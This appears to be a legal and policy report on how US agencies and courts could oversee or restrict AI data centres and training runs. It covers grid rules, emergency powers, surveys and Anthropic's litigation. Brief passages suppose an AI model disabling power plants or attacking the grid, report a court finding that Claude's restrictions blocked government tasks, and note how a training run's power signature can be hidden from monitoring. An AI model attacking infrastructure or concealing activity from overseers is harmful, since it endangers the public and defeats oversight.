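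FERC also avoided deciding Wright's broadest claim. It asserted exclusive authority over how grid operators study the transmission service that a large load needs, and over the resulting transmission rates. It left retail terms, the choice of retail supplier and siting to the states, and said it did not yet need to settle its jurisdiction over the rest of the process. This narrower claim makes the orders easier to defend than a national rule on connections. The law firm White & Case still sees a possible weakness, because FERC drew its evidence mainly from the general rulemaking rather than from a separate case for each region.

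Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC had not dealt with who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). PJM then proposed to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9 because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

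In March, FERC had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted large loads to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies IMM Complaint Establish PJM Authority Reject Large Loads*). FERC has thus twice declined to approve a way to hold data centers back for lack of power.

Grid operators filed new proposals in mid-November. PJM wanted to study large loads and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC may not accept that timetable, because it had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large load. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The law firm McGuireWoods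 notes that FERC also left the national rulemaking open.

### Monitoring, forecasts and remote disconnection

FERC's preliminary findings on PJM indicate what data centers may have to accept. The commission was concerned that the tariff lacked requirements for:

- hourly load forecasts and live readings from the site
- monitors that can record changes too fast for ordinary grid instruments
- equipment that lets PJM disconnect a load remotely to protect the grid
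- limits on how quickly a load can rise or fall
- rules on staying connected through brief disturbances

The last of these addresses a known danger. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, data centers switched to backup power and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of load in just over a minute. Losing that much load so suddenly can push voltage and frequency too high.

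The new duties would formally fall on the transmission customer, usually the data center's utility, which would pass them on by contract. The customer would also have to describe the load's characteristics and disclose any similar pending requests for the same data center, which would make it harder to hold places in several queues. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that in October the Energy Department urged FERC to support continuous tracking of whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled.

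Officials interested in computing power may find connection requests more useful than readings from a finished site, because a request can reveal a large data center many months before its chips start running.

### Whether AI safety could be a condition of service

If grid operators can disconnect a data center remotely, someone may propose using that ability for AI safety. FERC could, for example, approve a tariff under which a developer gets transmission service only after passing a safety review. Supporters could argue that FERC must ensure just and reasonable terms, that it regulates in the public interest, and that an AI model that can disable power plants threatens the grid.

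FERC probably could not use its authority over electricity to impose AI safety requirements on data centers. It regulates transmission, wholesale sales and practices that directly affect their rates, and the safety of a model does not directly affect those rates. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor could not forbid employment discrimination by power companies, because the "public interest" in the Federal Power Act means plentiful energy at just and reasonable rates, not the general welfare. The commission could still stop companies from charging customers for the costs of illegal discrimination. AI safety seems at least as remote from electricity rates as employment discrimination is.

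The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination, so treating customers differently requires a reason connected to the service. Suppose two data centers each draw a steady 100 megawatts through identical equipment, but one trains a frontier model and the other processes bank payments. The grid operator has no electrical reason to treat them differently. If the training load instead swings by 50 megawatts every few seconds, the operator can require batteries or software to smooth it, but it should require the same of a steel mill with similar swings.

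A grid operator might still have grounds to ask whether a site will mainly train models or serve customers, so that it can study the effect on the grid. Thousands of chips in a training run start and pause together, while services for customers tend to be busier at certain times of day. The operator would have much more trouble justifying a request for the number of operations in a training run or the results of safety tests. Similarly, it could require protection against hacking for the controls that connect a data center to the grid, but not for model weights.

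### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy secretary act during a war or an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The secretary can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, without prior notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

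The section does not mention consumption, so the secretary has a better case for ordering a utility to send power elsewhere than for ordering a data center to switch off its chips, although either order could stop the computing. The secretary can also use the section to draw on a data center's own generators. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. A data center that runs on backup power frees grid electricity for others and may be able to keep computing.

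The words "other causes" come at the end of a list of supply problems, and the remedies all concern the supply of electricity. Both facts would weaken an administration's argument that the words cover a dangerous training run. A severe shortage could justify cutting power to large data centers throughout a region, but officials would find it hard to justify singling out one developer because of its model. To write a sensible order, they would need to know about a site's load and generators, not what it was computing.

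Section 215A covers grid security emergencies, such as an imminent cyberattack on critical electrical equipment. Once the president declares one in writing, the secretary can order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. These orders can bind users of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners and operators. If a model running in a data center were attacking the grid, the secretary would have a plausible case for disconnecting the building.

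This power is probably the closest energy law comes to letting officials stop an AI system because of what it is doing. Officials could also justify asking what was running at the data center. The power would not cover a training run that might produce a dangerous model months later.

### Reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them. FERC can tell NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. This authority comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act and covers "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", including those in Texas. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

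NERC has traditionally applied its standards to utilities, generators and grid operators. In 2025 Wright asked NERC to consider whether large loads needed new registration categories or standards. NERC had issued recommendations on large loads that September, and published a draft guideline in May 2026. Neither document has the force of a standard. With a suitable registration category, NERC could impose duties on data centers directly instead of through their utilities.

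Such standards could require a data center to share technical models of its load, stay connected through disturbances and reduce its use in an emergency. They would have to serve reliable operation, which the act ties to preventing instability, uncontrolled separation of parts of the grid and cascading failures. A standard could therefore regulate abrupt changes in load from AI training, but it could not limit the number of computing operations or require tests of what the finished model can do.

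### Mandatory energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, probably has the clearest power to question data centers directly. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 covers businesses engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". A data center that draws tens of megawatts is plainly a major consumer, whether its electricity comes from a utility or from its own turbines.

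The EIA already runs a mandatory survey of manufacturers that asks how much energy they use for purposes such as heating materials and driving machinery. A similar survey of data centers could ask how much electricity goes to cooling, AI training and services for customers. The agency could defend those questions because the answers would help it forecast demand. It would find it harder to justify questions about a model's hacking ability, which are difficult to connect to energy statistics.

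The procedure the Energy Information Administration (EIA) follows can matter as much as its authority. In January 2024 the EIA obtained emergency approval from the White House budget office for a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners. An industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping public comment. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA soon dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was mainly about the rules for approving government questionnaires, so it did not prevent the EIA from conducting a survey after a normal public comment period. In 2026 the EIA began pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia.

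Surveys cannot reduce a data center's load or set conditions on its connection. The EIA also collects some answers under a law that restricts them to statistical use. This may make companies more candid, but officials could not use those answers against a particular developer.

### The Defense Production Act's energy powers

Section 101(c) of the DPA is meant to maximize domestic energy supplies. It lets officials prioritize contracts for materials, equipment and services, or allocate those items, if they are scarce, critical and essential to energy projects. Officials must also find that the projects could not reasonably go ahead without this help. Trump's orders of March and September 2026 gave the Energy secretary freer use of the act's energy powers but could not expand those powers.

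If a utility and a data center both want the same transformer, the secretary could use these powers to put the utility's order first. The DPA also applies to fuel. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used it to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric during California's power crisis.

The section is less suitable for rationing electricity. Congress designated energy a "strategic and critical material" in the Defense Production Act (DPA), but said that this gave the president no new authority for mandatory allocation of electricity. A plan to divide electricity among data centers would have to rely on the DPA's general allocation authority, which requires findings about shortages. The secretary could use the DPA's separate authority to collect information to ask about load and backup generators, but the energy provisions add no grounds for asking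 what a company is training.

### What a training run looks like on a meter

Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The energy needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) × 1,400 watts = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours.

An average load of 40 megawatts over 100 days, or 2,400 hours, comes to 96 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 9,000 American homes use in a year.

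A GB300 needs less energy for the same work. The table assumes that it performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 40% of its theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, and draws 2.1 kilowatts with overhead. The last row assumes that the chip works twice as fast at 8-bit precision while drawing the same power.

| Chips | Energy for 10²⁶ operations | Average load over 100 days | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
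| H100, 16-bit | 97 GWh | 40 MW | 29,000 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 58 GWh | 24 MW | 11,600 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 29 GWh | 12 MW | 5,800 |

A data center built only for one of these runs would fall below FERC's suggested 50-megawatt threshold in all three cases. Wright's 20-megawatt threshold would cover the first two. The largest AI data centers draw far more than 50 megawatts, so either threshold would cover them. A smaller developer could stay under FERC's threshold by spreading the run over more days. With GB300s at 16-bit precision, it would need more than 50 megawatts only to finish in less than about 49 days.

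Officials can use a site's electricity meter to estimate the most computing it could have done, but only if they know which chips it has. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 30 days uses 72 gigawatt-hours. At the 16-bit speeds above, that is enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s or 1.2 × 10²⁶ on GB300s. The same meter reading could therefore come from a run below or above the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

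Chips in a training run calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall every few seconds. An hourly average hides this pattern, but the fast monitors FERC is considering could detect it. Developers can smooth the swings with batteries or dummy calculations, which helps the grid but also makes training harder to recognize. Strict limits on these swings could therefore leave officials with less evidence of what a site is doing.

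Even a complete record of electricity use would not show whether a site had trained one large model or ten small ones, who its customers were, or what the models could do. A developer could also split a training run among several buildings. Four sites drawing 10 megawatts each could together carry the average load of the H100 run, and each site's meter would show only modest use.

### Generating power on site

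A data center can avoid many grid rules by generating its own electricity. In 2024 the AI company xAI used trailer-mounted gas turbines at its Memphis data center while it waited for more grid power. A site with no grid connection takes no transmission service, so FERC has no service terms to regulate. FERC's general jurisdiction also excludes power plants and lines that carry power consumed entirely by their owner. A large gas plant would still normally need air pollution permits and a fuel supply.

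Officials could still collect information about a data center that runs on its own off-grid power plant. The EIA could survey it as a major energy consumer, although the agency's main inventory of power plants has traditionally covered only grid-connected plants. Section 311 of the Federal Power Act also lets FERC investigate electricity generation "however produced", even outside its usual jurisdiction, to help it recommend legislation. Neither power would let officials shut the site down or place safety conditions on its electricity supply.

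FERC has more control if the data center keeps a grid connection. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* explains that FERC has claimed jurisdiction over the connection of generators that share a site with a large load, while states decide who may sell power to that load. Without separate metering, a 300-megawatt data center with a 280-megawatt plant on site could look like a 20-megawatt customer.

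PJM's new rules would make that harder to hide. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's tariff did not deal clearly with these arrangements. It largely upheld that decision in its June 2026 *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*. PJM must offer new services to customers willing to limit how much they draw from the grid. The National Law Review describes a 50-megawatt limit on subtracting on-site generation from a customer's load, with an exclusion for backup power. Two of the new services require a data center to have its own meter and equipment that limits its draw, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. PJM could then see the full 300 megawatts.

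A developer that leaves the grid entirely still has to buy turbines, and the Energy secretary could delay the developer by giving utilities' turbine orders priority under the Defense Production Act. The secretary would first have to find that the turbines were scarce and that utilities needed the help to expand energy supplies, so concern about the developer's model would not be enough.

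## How courts are likely to limit these powers

Few judges have ruled on orders about computing power, so forecasts have to rely on older cases and Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk. Courts would probably uphold most factual reporting requirements and most conditions on exports. They would be much more skeptical of an order to stop a training run inside the United States. But Congress has made some government actions hard to challenge in court, and an order can achieve its purpose before a court decides whether it is lawful.

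### Presidential power after Youngstown

Judges usually assess a president's authority with a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Jackson described three situations:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances.
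3. Congress has opposed the action. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot limit.

A president who uses a rated order to get cloud computing time is in a strong legal position, because Congress authorized these orders in the Defense Production Act (DPA). The position would be weak if the president told American developers to stop training AI models without citing a statute. Justice Jackson thought Congress had opposed Truman's seizure of the steel mills, partly because in 1947 it had declined to let presidents seize plants during labor disputes. A developer could similarly argue that Congress rejected broad control of civilian industry when it limited the DPA in 1953.

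The government would argue that Congress has said nothing about training runs. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But presidents have no comparable tradition of stopping companies from developing commercial software. A claim of constitutional power to repel a sudden attack would be more persuasive if a model were already disabling hospitals than if officials only feared what an unfinished model might do.

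### How judges read broad statutes

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Commerce Department therefore could not win a case about Fable merely by showing that "technology" can reasonably be read to include access to a model.

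Chief Justice Roberts also wrote in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion, and that a word like "appropriate" can be a sign of this. The DPA's phrase "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" fits that description well. A judge would still decide whether the power to "allocate" chips includes ordering a company to leave them idle, but would probably be much more reluctant to question whether moving chips to a military project helps national defense.

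An agency's view can still carry some weight if it is well reasoned and consistent over time. The need for consistency may hurt BIS in a dispute over its November 2026 rule, because the bureau had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

#### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the government can lose even when its reading of a statute is plausible. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that a little-used part of an old statute let it shift the country's power generation away from coal. An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) capping AI training runs would be similar, because officials would be using a 1950 supply law in an untried way to control one of the country's largest industries.

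It is unclear whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security statutes. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries under an immigration provision that it said "exudes deference to the President in every clause". Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion. The DPA's wording also gives the president broad discretion.

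However, the Supreme Court struck down President Biden's student debt cancellation in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), even though the statute let officials "waive or modify" loan rules during a national emergency. The tariff ruling left the question open because only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine.

If judges relax the doctrine for national security, the change should help an order about chip sales to China more than an order about an American company's research. Otherwise officials could avoid the doctrine by describing almost any industrial policy as defense. A demand for information is also less likely to trigger the doctrine, because a company that reports its chips can still use them.

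### Whether models and training choices are speech

Developers could also argue that restrictions on models violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was expression and that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel expressed no view on object code, the compiled form that computers run. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rule before the judges decided the case.

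Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This seems reasonable, because programmers exchange ideas by reading one another's source code, while nobody can read billions of weights that way. A developer could answer that the weights reflect human choices. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of values, as the D.C. Circuit described in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether that would hold if a company handed those choices to an AI system.

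Whether a restriction violates free speech rights may depend on what the government restricts. An order to retrain a model so that it gives different answers about politics would raise an obvious free speech problem, but a limit on the number of operations in a training run applies regardless of the model's output. Developers could cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, and argue that AI depends on computing power as newspapers depend on ink. But that tax singled out the press, whereas a limit on large training runs would also cover models that design proteins or predict the weather.

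Courts usually ask whether a speech restriction that does not depend on content serves an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied that test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's security concerns. However, Congress had passed that law specifically for TikTok, and an official relying on a general statute could not claim the same support from Congress.

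Licensing also lets officials silence someone by delaying a decision, without ever refusing permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required prompt decisions and prompt judicial review. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which applied "until further notice", set no such deadline. Mark and Scher think a system for approving models would probably survive if it had adequate procedures. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

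### Safety reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, but under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. Courts have rarely objected to requirements to file tax returns or accident reports. A requirement to report how many chips a company owns, or how it guards its AI models' weights, looks similar.

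A developer's best precedent is probably *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 ruling on a California law about children's privacy. The law required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and write plans to reduce that risk. The state had to keep the reports confidential, but a federal appeals court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

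The DPA's confidentiality rules might therefore not defeat a compelled speech claim. Officials could reduce the risk by asking for facts, such as the results of hacking tests a company has already run, even if those results are embarrassing. Requiring a company to write an essay on whether its model endangers society would be much closer to what the court rejected. Biden's reporting order mostly required facts, but the open-ended safety questions that BIS later proposed might have been vulnerable to a compelled speech claim.

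### Trade secrets and searches

A trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay for taking it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking that required compensation if the law had promised confidentiality. It found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data in return for permission to sell a pesticide, knowing that the agency might disclose it.

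A developer that files a Defense Production Act (DPA) report gets no license in return, so the government could not easily describe the report as part of a bargain. But officials do not destroy a trade secret's value if they keep the report confidential, and if they published it, the usual remedy would be compensation. A trade secret claim is therefore more useful for limiting what the government does with a report than for refusing to file one.

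The Fourth Amendment also limits searches of businesses. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may generally demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. Questions about large computing clusters would probably meet this test, but a demand for every internal message about AI safety might not.

Before punishing a business for refusing to hand over records, officials must usually give it a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker (*City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, 2015). BIS can meet this requirement by taking a refusal to court. Rules that require regular bulk reporting are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data on their hosts every month. A cloud provider could cite that case against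 a rule requiring it to report on all its customers, though a rule limited to very large foreign training runs would be much narrower.

An inspector who wants to enter a data center and count chips would normally need the owner's consent or a warrant. The Supreme Court required a warrant for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), although inspectors can get such warrants with less evidence than police need. There are exceptions for a few businesses with a history of close regulation, such as gun dealers and mines, but data centers do not have that history.

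### Who can sue, and over what

The company that receives an order can normally sue, and so can a customer that loses a service because of it, as Legion did over Fable. Someone whose only complaint is that the government should do more about dangerous AI usually cannot sue. Foreign companies that operate entirely abroad generally cannot claim constitutional rights, which makes it harder for a Malaysian data center to challenge the November chip rule.

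Lawsuits against federal agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside an agency's decision as unlawful or poorly reasoned. But Congress exempted the Commerce Department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still claim that Commerce violated its constitutional rights or acted beyond its powers (*ultra vires*).

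The shipping company FedEx argued that Commerce had no authority to penalize it for carrying packages that it did not know violated export rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed to consider the claim but required FedEx to show a clear and extreme error, and FedEx lost. The Supreme Court has likened such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. If Anthropic had challenged the June letter on this ground, it would have had to show that treating a reply as an export was plainly wrong under ECRA, not just that its own reading was better.

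The DPA exempts regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary rulemaking procedures, but it requires public comment, which officials can waive in urgent cases. It does not expressly bar judicial review. However, the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own decisions, and the DPA repeatedly leaves matters to what the president "deems" necessary. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that similar wording prevented ordinary review of a decision to fire a CIA employee. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* notes that the ruling still allowed constitutional claims.

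IEEPA has no comparable exemption, so companies can usually bring ordinary court challenges to actions that Treasury and Commerce take under it. A company that objects to a FERC order must first ask the commission to reconsider and can then go directly to an appeals court.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The dispute over Anthropic's contract terms produced the most direct evidence of how judges treat security claims against an American AI developer. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could not do any business with it. He made the formal determination on March 3. The Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked these measures and noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

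Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 procurement law, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

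#### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism of the government, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misread section 3252. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify.

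Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on security but compared its claims with its conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA to force the company to supply its technology. The day after the designation became final, a Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

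Anthropic lost its argument that Trump's order to the agencies violated the separation of powers under *Youngstown*, although it won against most of the agencies on other grounds. Lin reasoned that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation, citing *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), and that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. *Youngstown* is therefore harder to use in practice than its fame suggests.

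#### The ruling in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The court also found that Hegseth had acted because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because it supported regulation.

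The D.C. Circuit majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, which does not require bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, thinks the decision could let officials coerce suppliers. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

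Supporters of the government think judges should leave this choice to the military. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court majority in Washington wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

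Different statutory wording explains much of the split between the two courts. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

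### How far the lesson carries over

In the Washington case, the government was acting as a buyer, and buyers can usually choose their suppliers. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. But an order limiting what a developer may train for private customers would be regulation, which needs clearer support from Congress. The 2018 law specifically authorizes officials to exclude a risky supplier, while no statute specifically authorizes them to stop a risky training run.

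Some of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still help the government in other cases. Judges who accept the Pentagon's prediction that Claude might fail during an operation may also accept Commerce's prediction that a foreign intelligence service might misuse a model. They may also interpret broad statutory terms broadly. But judges who defer to the government on the size of a risk would still have to decide what the statute means, including whether a reply to a prompt is an export.

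Just Security proposes that courts defer to real operational judgments and scrutinize punishments presented as security measures more closely. Under this approach, an order for cloud capacity during a cyberattack would be more likely to survive than one that singled out a company after a public quarrel. The approach is less helpful for a rule that limits every developer's training runs equally, which is neither a military decision nor a punishment, so a case about such a rule would depend mostly on the statute.

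### How an unlawful order can still work

The Northern District of California found that agencies began dropping Anthropic's products within hours of Trump's post. One of the company's partners switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Some of the alarm came from Hegseth's ban, which was broader than the section 3252 designation. The government later admitted that the ban had no statutory basis but never withdrew it. In court, its lawyers said that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley. By then, many customers had already reacted to the broader ban.

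Courts can act quickly. Lin blocked the measures in her case 17 days after Anthropic sued. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case proceeded. Clearinghouse reports that the court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) lists Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic, among the three judges named on that order.

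The court expedited the case but still took 200 days from petition to judgment. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete nearly seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. A developer that had to leave those chips idle until it won could fall far behind its competitors.

Many disputes will end before a court rules, as Legion's did when the government lifted its order. A company that still wants a ruling can cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government removed him from the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on it. But a developer that has regained its customers may see little reason to keep suing an agency whose cooperation it needs. A victory might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court generally barred judges from issuing injunctions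 that protect people outside the case. It left open whether a judge could cancel a rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but companies challenging export controls cannot ordinarily use that act.

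## How fast each power acts and how easily it is undone

Officials can block an export the same day they decide to. They took 88 days to impose one version of a duty to report on AI training, and another version never took effect. Some quickly adopted measures have lasted, while officials dropped one of the most elaborate rules two days before companies had to comply with most of it. A measure's survival has depended more on whether the next people in charge wanted to keep it than on how quickly officials adopted it.

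### The record in days

The table shows the time from the day an official signed, filed or announced a decision to the day companies had to comply. For measures still in force, the last column runs to December 5, 2026.

| Instrument | Days until binding | What ended it or could end it | Days it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to Nvidia, August 2022 (ECRA) | 0 | A general rule replaced it | About 42, and the controls continued |
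| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (ECRA) | 0 | Commerce lifted it | 18 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (ECRA) | 122 planned | Non-enforcement, then repeal | 675 on the books, with its main duties never enforced |
| Remote-access chip rule, November 2026 (ECRA) | 3, or 93 for data centers already serving Chinese companies | A new BIS rule could end it | 16 so far |
| Survey of AI developers, January 2024 (DPA) | 88 | It was a one-time request | The order behind it lasted 448 |
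| Quarterly AI reports, proposed September 2024 (DPA) | Never binding | BIS left the rule unfinished | 0 |
| Rated order (DPA) | Up to 15 working days to accept or reject | Delivery or cancellation | Length of the order |
| Tariffs on Chinese goods, February 2025 (IEEPA) | 3 | Supreme Court ruling | 381 |
| Cloud customer checks, ordered January 2021 (IEEPA) | Never binding | Commerce left the rule unfinished | 0 |
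| Order to a Michigan coal plant, May 2025 (Federal Power Act) | 0 | Expires unless the Energy secretary renews it | 90 per order, with renewals |
| Large-load orders to grid operators, June 2026 (FERC) | 170 so far, with the main proposals pending | FERC could accept, change or drop the proposals | Not yet known |

These cases are too few and too different for averages to mean much. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, so the 88 days it took don't show how quickly it could have acted. The tariffs were unrelated to computing power, but they are good recent evidence of how quickly a president can impose a broad measure under IEEPA.

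### Rules without a comment period

Congress exempted rules issued under ECRA from the usual sequence of proposal, public comment and a 30-day wait before taking effect. BIS can therefore publish an interim final rule and require licenses under it the same day.

The DPA's exemption is narrower, because the DPA itself requires at least 30 days of public comment and written answers to the comments. An official can postpone those steps by finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make them impracticable. The regulation is then temporary, and the public must still get 30 days to comment before it becomes final. Rated orders and individual surveys are not regulations, so the DPA lets officials send them without a comment period.

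IEEPA has no such exemption, so agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for foreign affairs. The Treasury regularly issues sanctions rules without first asking for comments. Commerce moved more slowly on its proposal to identify foreign cloud customers, asking for public comment twice. The rule would have changed how American cloud companies sign up customers, so Commerce had practical reasons to seek comment whether or not the law required it.

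BIS must still send its significant rules for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, as presidents since Clinton have required agencies to do. The executive order behind this review exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of civilian goods. Officials outside the Commerce Department can therefore delay a chip rule that Congress would let BIS issue immediately.

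### Clearing a questionnaire

Surveys face a different obstacle. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies needs OIRA's approval. The agency first publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then submits the questionnaire to OIRA, which has up to 60 days to decide and must allow 30 of them for more comments. The full schedule is

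60 + 60 = 120 days,

not counting the time it takes to write the questions. OIRA's approval lasts up to three years. In an emergency, OIRA can approve a survey much faster, but for no more than 180 days. If a questionnaire that needs approval has no valid approval number, the government cannot punish a company for leaving it blank, even under the DPA.

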